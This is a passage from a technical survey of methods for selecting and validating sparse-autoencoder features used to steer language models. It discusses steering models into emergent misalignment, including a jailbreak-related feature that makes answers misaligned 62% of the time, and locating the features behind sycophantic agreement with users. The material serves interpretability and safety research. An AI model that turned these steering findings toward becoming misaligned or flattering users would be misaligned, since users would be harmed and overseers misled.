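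Khan and colleagues' geometric measurements ranked a random easy feature above a random hard one 61% to 82% of the time, depending on the model and layer. But a regression explained almost none of the variation in the strength required. Geometry might therefore help someone decide which features to try first, but not how strongly to push them.

The proposed mechanism is that steering a feature also pushes along its neighbours' decoder directions, which adds to the effect when the neighbours also promote refusal. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing by 10 along one also moves the residual stream by 3 along the other. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of features that were easy to steer were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard ones. However, a feature whose neighbours point towards refusal probably points that way too,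 which could make it easy to steer regardless of crowding. Khan and colleagues tested only refusal, so we can't separate these explanations using their data.

The relationship also did not hold in Qwen3-8B. There, the features that never reached the threshold tended to be in denser neighbourhoods, the opposite of what the mechanism predicts. Among the features that did reach it, density was unrelated to the required strength.

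### One feature, many effects

Each of these scores gives a feature one number, as if it had one effect. The ablations that Hoang and colleagues ran on Gemma 2 2B test this assumption. For each feature, they took up to 64 contexts, rescaled the logit changes in each one to a vector $v_i$ of length one and calculated the average similarity between contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} v_i\cdot v_k .$$

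If removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same direction, $C = 1$. If the directions are unrelated, $C$ is close to 0. It follows from the formula that the average of the $n$ vectors has length

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,C}{n}} .$$

With 64 contexts and $C = 0$, this is 1/8, so averaging the logit changes would make the feature's effect look an eighth as large as it is in each context.

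The table compares two groups of features, combining results from three autoencoders and leaving out features with too few usable contexts. The first group came from a method that looks for features that can change which country the model assigns to a city. The second contains features that were active on at least 90% of the examples in at least one of four tasks: copying a sequence, matching words to labels, applying made-up rules and translating words. A feature that met this threshold in several tasks can count more than once.

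| Pattern of logit changes | Features tied to facts | Features tied to copying, rules or translation |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| A few directions, or a weaker version of this | 2,032 (19%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Two opposite directions, or several clusters | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 (24%) | 74 (31%) |
| No pattern assigned | 5,960 (56%) | 159 (67%) |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

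Fact features had more structured effects than the other features, but these effects usually spanned a few directions rather than one. For example, removing a feature for France might raise the logits for other countries in one context and for languages other than French in another.

The difference between the groups may partly reflect how the researchers chose them. A feature that is active on 90% of copying examples must be active for many different answers, so it is unlikely to always favour the same one. All the data also come from layer 12 of 26, and Arad and colleagues found that input and output scores both tend to be low in the middle of the model. Single directions could be more common in later layers.

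Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit of whatever word the model is copying, and each of 100 prompts requires a different word. Removing the feature lowers the correct word's logit by 2 on every prompt, but it lowers the logit of any one of these words by an average of only 0.02 across all 100 prompts. The feature looks important by the first measure but not by the second, although its activations are the same in both. Steering has a similar problem, because turning the feature up doesn't consistently make any fixed set of words more likely.

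Attribution can handle this case if the output measure tracks each prompt's correct answer. The resulting score shows how much the feature contributes to copying, but not which word it will promote on a new prompt.

### Testing labels from top-activating text

A label based on top-activating text can be wrong about what activates a feature, how the feature affects the output, or both. Ronge and colleagues tested labels for features of Llama 3.1 8B by steering. Some features had the effect their labels suggested. Turning up a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from margaritas to coffee, and turning up a feature for lists made the model explain photosynthesis in a list.

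In other cases the label was wrong, but the trigger and effect matched. The feature that was supposed to detect coffee also fired on "coffin", and when the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also fired on "exposure" in photography. Suppressing it made the model avoid the word when discussing camera settings. Both features seem to concern a word or a string of letters, and the automatic labels described a narrower meaning.

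A label may also fail to distinguish one feature from another. Ronge and colleagues found three features in different layers with the same label, "references to coffee", that fired on different parts of a coffee-related passage and had different effects when steered. The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Slightly amplifying a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and doubling the strength changed it to tennis. These are selected examples, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

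In these tests, steering worked best in the middle layers and had little effect in later ones, whereas Arad and colleagues found the best steering features in later layers. Steering strength may be one reason for the difference. Arad and colleagues scale it by the largest activation on the prompt, and activations tend to grow with depth, so their steering was probably stronger in later layers.

A label can also correctly describe what activates a feature but fail to predict the effect of steering it at a different strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that the usual check, steering one feature at one typical strength, covers only one cell of a larger grid. The grid's columns are steering strengths, and its rows are interventions (steering one feature, steering several together, or pushing in a random direction).

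In Qwen3-1.7B, they examined a feature whose top passages suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", as in statements that the model has no feelings. They asked the model questions about its identity and counted how often it gave such a disclaimer:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature up made the disclaimers disappear, which shouldn't happen if the feature simply produced them. At +500, the model often spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead, but only 12 of the 96 answers avoided heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

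The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B. Turning down a similar feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from its label. It also raised the share in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, an effect not expected from the label. About 89% of these answers avoided heavy repetition, and their vocabulary was nearly as varied as before.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for similar switches in 50 Qwen features and found no other convincing case. This doesn't show that switches are rare, because strengths large enough to change Qwen's style usually damaged its text, and the search rule would have missed the disclaimer feature. The study also based its labels on its own prompts. The top-activating passages from a larger collection might have revealed the second voice.

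A standard check for repeated words and very short answers missed the damage in some sets of answers whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Measuring the text's likelihood under the original model doesn't solve the problem, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Arad and colleagues faced this risk because they chose steering strengths partly by how predictable the text was to a language model. They reduced it by excluding strengths that produced more than three listed tokens per text on average.

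When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three features in Qwen, including the disclaimer feature, the model still gave sensible recipes and instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together at the same strength, it sometimes kept the format of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 answers across six prompts. Suppressing five other sets of three features often damaged the text in other ways, but never produced this effect in 360 answers.

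Part of the effect could come from the size of the change, since suppressing three features together moves the residual stream almost twice as far as suppressing one. Suppressing a single feature twice as strongly produced the codes in 1 of 90 answers. That is a lower rate than 7 in 72, but the samples are small enough that the true difference could be modest. Random changes of about the same size produced the codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers, so size alone can't explain them. An ablation score that tests one feature at a time could rate all three as unnecessary for writing a recipe.

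## Choosing features for a behaviour

To learn why a model flatters its users or gives bad medical advice, researchers have to find a few relevant features among thousands or millions. The most direct method is to steer with every feature, sample answers and grade them. At one minute per feature, this would take almost four years for an autoencoder with two million features. Researchers therefore shortlist features using a score that is quick to compute, and run the steering test only on those, which means they never test an important feature if its score is too low to make the shortlist.

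### Prompts with and without the concept

Ranking features by their global maximum is a poor way to choose candidates because it gives the same list for every behaviour. Templeton and colleagues instead started with the features that were most active on a relevant prompt, but these often responded to syntax, punctuation or particular words. They got better results by keeping only features that fired on every prompt in a set containing the concept and on no prompt in a set without it. Negative examples mattered most for images, because some features fired strongly on almost any picture. After they removed features that also fired on a photo of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge was the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

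The positive prompts remove features whose high maximum comes from unrelated text, and the negative prompts remove features that fire on nearly everything. Some irrelevant features will still pass by chance. A feature that fires on a random half of all prompts has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all of five positive prompts and none of five negative ones, so an autoencoder with 131,072 such features would produce 128 false matches on average. With ten prompts of each kind, the average falls to about 0.1. Most real features fire much less often, so chance matches are rarer. But adding prompts doesn't remove features that respond to irrelevant wording if all the positive prompts share it.

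Negative prompts need to resemble the positive ones. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could find the feature for a given concept in Gemma 2 9B by writing their own prompts. Claude Opus 5 was looking for a feature about cats and found one with an activation of 32.9 on a sentence about cats. The same feature reached 44.0 on "Copycat killer" and 24.5 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters "cat", and the agent rejected it. Another agent, GLM-5.2, wrote good negative prompts but ignored the results. For the concept of clinical symptoms, it chose a feature that had an activation of 70 on a medical history with no symptoms in it.

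Agents were better at finding features that detect a concept than features that produce it. On detection, the best agent scored 92.9 and the reference features 98.9, where 100 means that every text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than every text without it. On steering, the best agent scored 31.5 and the reference features 57.8. The researchers used the evaluation texts to choose the reference features, so the comparison somewhat favours the reference features.

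One agent found a Portuguese feature that ranked about 643rd by activation on Portuguese text, while the reference feature ranked 13th. Both separated Portuguese from the other texts perfectly, and the lower-ranked feature steered slightly better, scoring 88.75 against 85. Someone who tested only the 100 most active features would have missed the better one, even with the right prompts. When texts were scored by their highest activation on this feature, an English text containing one Portuguese word could outrank some Portuguese sentences. Averaging the three highest activations in each text fixed this.

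### Contrast scores

A filter only records whether a feature fires. A contrast score also uses the size of the activation:

$$C_i = \bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-},$$

where $\bar f_i^{\,+}$ is the feature's average activation in the condition with the behaviour and $\bar f_i^{\,-}$ is its average in the condition without it. The conditions can be two sets of prompts, or two models reading the same prompts. A feature that is equally active in both gets a score of zero, however high its global maximum.

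In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general. They trained one version of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice in the same field. Both versions learned from the same kind of question, so feature changes caused only by the topic should roughly cancel when the versions are compared.

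The researchers ran the harmful and well-behaved versions of each model on 44 prompts and listed the 200 features whose average activation was highest in the harmful version relative to the well-behaved one. Most seemed unrelated to misalignment and responded to things like conversation structure or particular tokens. The researchers read the features' labels, picked about 30 candidates per model and steered the well-behaved version with each. Of the 126 candidates, 25 made the model misaligned while keeping its answers coherent. Steering with the strongest, a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to jailbreak attempts, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful training.

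A feature's contrast rank did not correlate with its steering effect. In three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same lists of 200. The random features produced an average misalignment rate of 0.06–0.2%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the features chosen by label. A high contrast score alone was therefore a weak sign that a feature could cause misalignment. The labels, some of which came from top-activating text, were a much better sign.

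A feature can differ between conditions without causing the difference in behaviour, for instance because it responds to the behaviour after it has occurred. Once a model has written something rude, features that detect rudeness will fire as it processes its own words. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found that the best place to collect activations for steering was the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the answer. Steering then succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, compared with about 20% when the activations came from text containing only the answer. Most of their steering methods used whole activation vectors, so the result may not fully apply to single features.

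A feature may also track wording that usually accompanies the behaviour. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that features can sharply separate reasoning from other text while encoding only a shallow cue. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a test for this that rewrites passages either to keep the reasoning but remove the telltale words, or to keep the words but remove the reasoning. For backtracking, ordinary token-level features detected fewer than 5% of the passages without telltale words, compared with 66% for features from an autoencoder trained on longer chunks of text.

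Finally, the residual stream vector may be longer in one condition. If every activation rises by 20%, a feature that starts at 50 gains 10, more than a relevant feature that goes from 0 to 6. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that some features chosen by contrast had correlations of up to 0.91 with the length of the residual stream vector. The same small dataset was used to choose the features and to show their differences, so some of the differences could also be due to chance.

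Correlation deals with part of the scale problem. If a share $p$ of the answers show the behaviour and the feature's activation has standard deviation $s_i$, its correlation with the behaviour is

$$r_i = \frac{C_i\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{s_i}.$$

Ranking features by their correlation with the behaviour removes the advantage that features with large activations have under both the maximum and the contrast score. For example, if half of the answers show the behaviour, a feature with a contrast score of 10 and a standard deviation of 50 has a correlation of 0.1, while a feature with a contrast score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a correlation of 0.5. Like the other activation scores, though, correlation can't show whether a feature affects the output.

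### Paired completions from one model

OpenAI's earlier work on emergent misalignment made its shortlist by comparing activations between two models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried attribution instead, which needs only the model that misbehaves. They studied one model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Their method works like this:

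1. Find prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. Sample a good and a bad completion for each. The researchers used 35 pairs for misalignment and 148 for undesirable validation.
2. For each completion, estimate how much each feature at each token of the prompt raised the completion's probability.
3. Subtract the good completion's score from the bad one's, then average over tokens and pairs.
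4. Keep the 100 features with the largest differences.
5. Steer with each of these features, sample new completions and have another model grade them.

Step 2 uses attribution with the average as its baseline. For feature $i$ at token $t$, the score is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t-\bar x)\cdot d_i\big),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's loss on the completion and $\bar x$ is the average activation vector over many prompts.

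Both completions follow the same prompt, and the model processes text from left to right, so $x_t$ is the same for both. The difference in step 3 is therefore

$$\delta^{\text{bad}}_{i,t}-\delta^{\text{good}}_{i,t} = \big((g^{\text{good}}_t-g^{\text{bad}}_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((x_t-\bar x)\cdot d_i\big).$$

An activation contrast at these tokens would be zero for every feature, so only the gradients differ between the two completions. Suppose the vector extends 3 further than average along one feature's direction, and the slope of the loss is −0.2 for the bad completion and 0.1 for the good one. The attributions are 0.6 and −0.3, a difference of 0.9. Suppose another feature is 30 above average, with a slope of −0.1 for both. Its attribution is 3 for each completion, but the difference is zero because it helps both equally.

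The formula uses the vector's projection onto the decoder direction instead of the activation the encoder computes. A feature can therefore get a high score while it is off, if its direction overlaps with that of a very active feature. Steering can't reveal this mistake, because it pushes along the direction whether or not the feature was on.

For comparison, Dupre la Tour and Mossing made a second list of the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They used features from each list to steer the misaligned model away from the behaviour and the aligned model towards it. In both case studies, the attribution list had more features that worked and a larger average effect than the activation list.

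However, the two lists use different comparisons as well as different scores. The attribution list compares good and bad completions from one model, whereas the activation list compares two models. Some of the attribution list's advantage could come from using pairs that share a prompt, since two models can differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. It would be cleaner to compute both scores on the same completions, contrasting activations on the completion tokens.

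The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both case studies. It was also the strongest feature on either list for steering the aligned model towards bad behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. GPT-5 described the text that most activated this feature as long-form political argumentation, but described the text produced by steering as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary". The researchers named the feature "provocative". Someone choosing candidates from labels based on top-activating text might have seen this feature labelled as political commentary and passed over it.

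This method needs prompts on which the model only sometimes misbehaves. If the model always misbehaves on a prompt, sampling it again won't provide a good completion to compare with. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise against using a completion from another model, because attribution is meant to explain what this model wrote.

### Selection from activations alone

Activation-based selection can still work well, especially when researchers test the features afterwards. Several groups have steered successfully with features they found without gradients.

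Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, recorded activations while a model generated answers, and correlated each feature's activation with whether the answer was correct. Their main version steers with the feature that has the highest positive correlation in each layer, all at once, and sets each feature's strength to its average activation on correct answers. Another version first tests the features and drops any that don't improve the results.

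The main version raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 52.2% to 55.5%, close to the 55.8% from fine-tuning. Among the answers that changed, 21% went from right to wrong, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. Much of the gain may come from answering in the right format. In one run, forcing the unsteered model to choose A, B, C or D gave 55.4% accuracy, while steering gave 56.3%. When the researchers removed the features labelled as formatting, 89% of the average gain remained, though features with other labels could also help with format.

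Steering with random features reduced accuracy to 6.3%. Guessing would give 25%, so the random features must have stopped the model from giving valid answers. This control shows that the choice of features matters, but it is easy to beat. A better control would use random features at strengths where the model can still give valid answers.

Correlation often selects features that fail when tested. On one test of social bias, the version that tests its candidates kept only 7 of 25 features in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept 24 of 31 for MMLU but only 5 of 31 for a harder version of MMLU. Steering also lowered average accuracy on school maths problems from 54.4% to 40.3%, and accuracy varied widely between runs. Cho and colleagues suggest that constant steering is unsuitable for these problems because different steps of a solution need different features.

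In these experiments, the useful maximum was each feature's highest activation over the generated answer. When the model had to refuse harmful requests, using this maximum gave a refusal rate of 67.5%, compared with 44.6% without steering and 0% using the average. A feature that fires at only a few important tokens has a very low average activation over a long answer.

Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to topics using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts. They looked for features whose firing frequency in a post predicted its tags, then kept the 50 best matches. On AxBench, these features steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning. Their method also required a minimum output score, but removing that requirement made little difference. Part of the improvement over earlier results could come from tuning the steering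 strength for each feature separately. The average also covers only topics for which they found a good feature.

A ranking can also miss features that belong together, because autoencoders sometimes split one concept among several similar features, some much less active than others. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found signs of this when steering with the top 100 features under several activation scores. They kept the top 50 and replaced the other 50 with a random draw from those ranked 51st to 150th. Some of the 32 random sets beat the original 100, although a few would probably do so by chance.

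One method starts with the highest-ranked features and adds others that point in similar directions, giving less weight to those that are less similar. It improved the success rate in all 24 combinations of two models, three tasks and four activation scores, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain was in making Llama 2 7B less toxic. Choosing features by the basic contrast score raised the success rate from 62.8% to 80.8%, and adding similar features raised it to 85.3%.

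The method takes neighbours only from a longer version of the same ranking, so it can't find a feature that ranks very low by activation score. It also depends on the starting features. For the same task in Gemma 2 2B, the five features with the highest contrast scores included one labelled as medical test results and another as differing perspectives in relationships. Liu and colleagues found that such features often had no useful neighbours.

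### A procedure

It makes sense to record several measures and see where they disagree. Suppose that someone wants to know why a model agrees with users who are wrong. They could compare prompts on which it agrees with prompts on which it corrects the user, and compute attribution from pairs of completions. Here are five invented features, all with decoder directions of length one:

| Feature | Global maximum | Task activation | Contrast score | Attribution difference | Group |
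|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-page code | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Globally large but idle |
| Start of a user's message | 45 | 40 | 0 | 0.01 | Globally large but idle |
| Praise | 50 | 20 | 12 | 1.5 | Globally large and used |
| User sounds certain | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1.1 | Small but used |
| Exclamation marks | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.01 | Neither |

The global maximum ranks the web-page feature first and the certainty feature last. The contrast score removes both idle features, meaning those with little estimated effect on this behaviour, but ranks exclamation marks above certainty. The feature for the start of a message counts as idle even though it is very active. Attribution identifies the two features that seem to matter.

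The cutoffs for "large" and "used" are arbitrary. A feature could count as large if its maximum is in the top tenth, and as used if the absolute value of its attribution exceeds nearly all those obtained by randomly swapping the good and bad labels within pairs. With 131,072 features, a 5% false-positive rate would include about 6,550 irrelevant ones, so either the cutoff must be much stricter or the later tests must remove them.

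Features that activate weakly but still matter to a behaviour are the easiest to miss. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) proposes limiting the share of false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features that have no connection of their own to the labels. But to make the calculation manageable, the method first keeps only the features with the highest average activation, so it may discard weak but important ones before testing them. Selecting features by attribution instead would avoid this, though the false-discovery calculation would then need separate data.

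The next step is to test the shortlist on new prompts by ablation and steering. The highest of 100,000 noisy scores will usually be an overestimate, so the chosen features will look better on the prompts used to select them than they really are. Steering in both directions is useful because Vetter and colleagues found that the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it. If control matters more than explanation, steering with a few inactive features is also useful, because they can still have a large effect when turned on.

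Random features show how much any push would change the output. Comparing the chosen features with random ones from the whole autoencoder tests the entire selection process. Vetter and colleagues drew their random features from the shortlist, so their comparison tests only what the final choice adds. Tan and colleagues used random directions of the same length, which control for the size of the push but may differ from real features in other ways.

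A control task checks whether the feature affects only the intended behaviour. In this example, the control could be questions on which the user is right. Without it, a feature that makes the model agree with everyone would look like a success. In one test from Cho and colleagues' refusal experiment, steering at the standard strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46% to 60%, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 2% to 22%.

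A feature that seems to track a behaviour may have a simpler explanation, which needs its own check. For example, a feature chosen for sentiment might merely detect words like "great" or "awful". *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that the activations of the top 20 features for sentiment had an average correlation of only 0.063 with the presence of such words, so these features were not just word detectors.

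The table shows roughly what each step would cost with 200 prompts for selection, a pair of completions for each, a shortlist of 100 features, 100 held-out prompts and five steering strengths:

| Step | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Global maximum | One run over a large text collection, or a lookup in a public database | Whether the feature is active on the task or affects the answer |
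| Task activation and contrast score | 200 forward passes | Causes that are equally active in both conditions |
| Attribution | 400 forward and backward passes | Features whose effect has levelled off, or that matter only through a large change |
| Ablation | 10,000 forward passes | Features whose work others take over |
| Steering | 50,000 generated and graded answers | Whether the feature contributed to the original behaviour |
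| Random features and control task | Up to as much again for each | Explanations that none of the controls covers |

Scoring features takes little compute compared with testing them. Cho and colleagues' whole process took about nine minutes for 4,000 questions on one graphics card, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing needed only 70 completions to compute attribution for misalignment. Most of the compute saved therefore comes from shortening the list before steering. Ablating the final features together takes only another 100 forward passes in this example and can reveal joint effects that single ablations miss.
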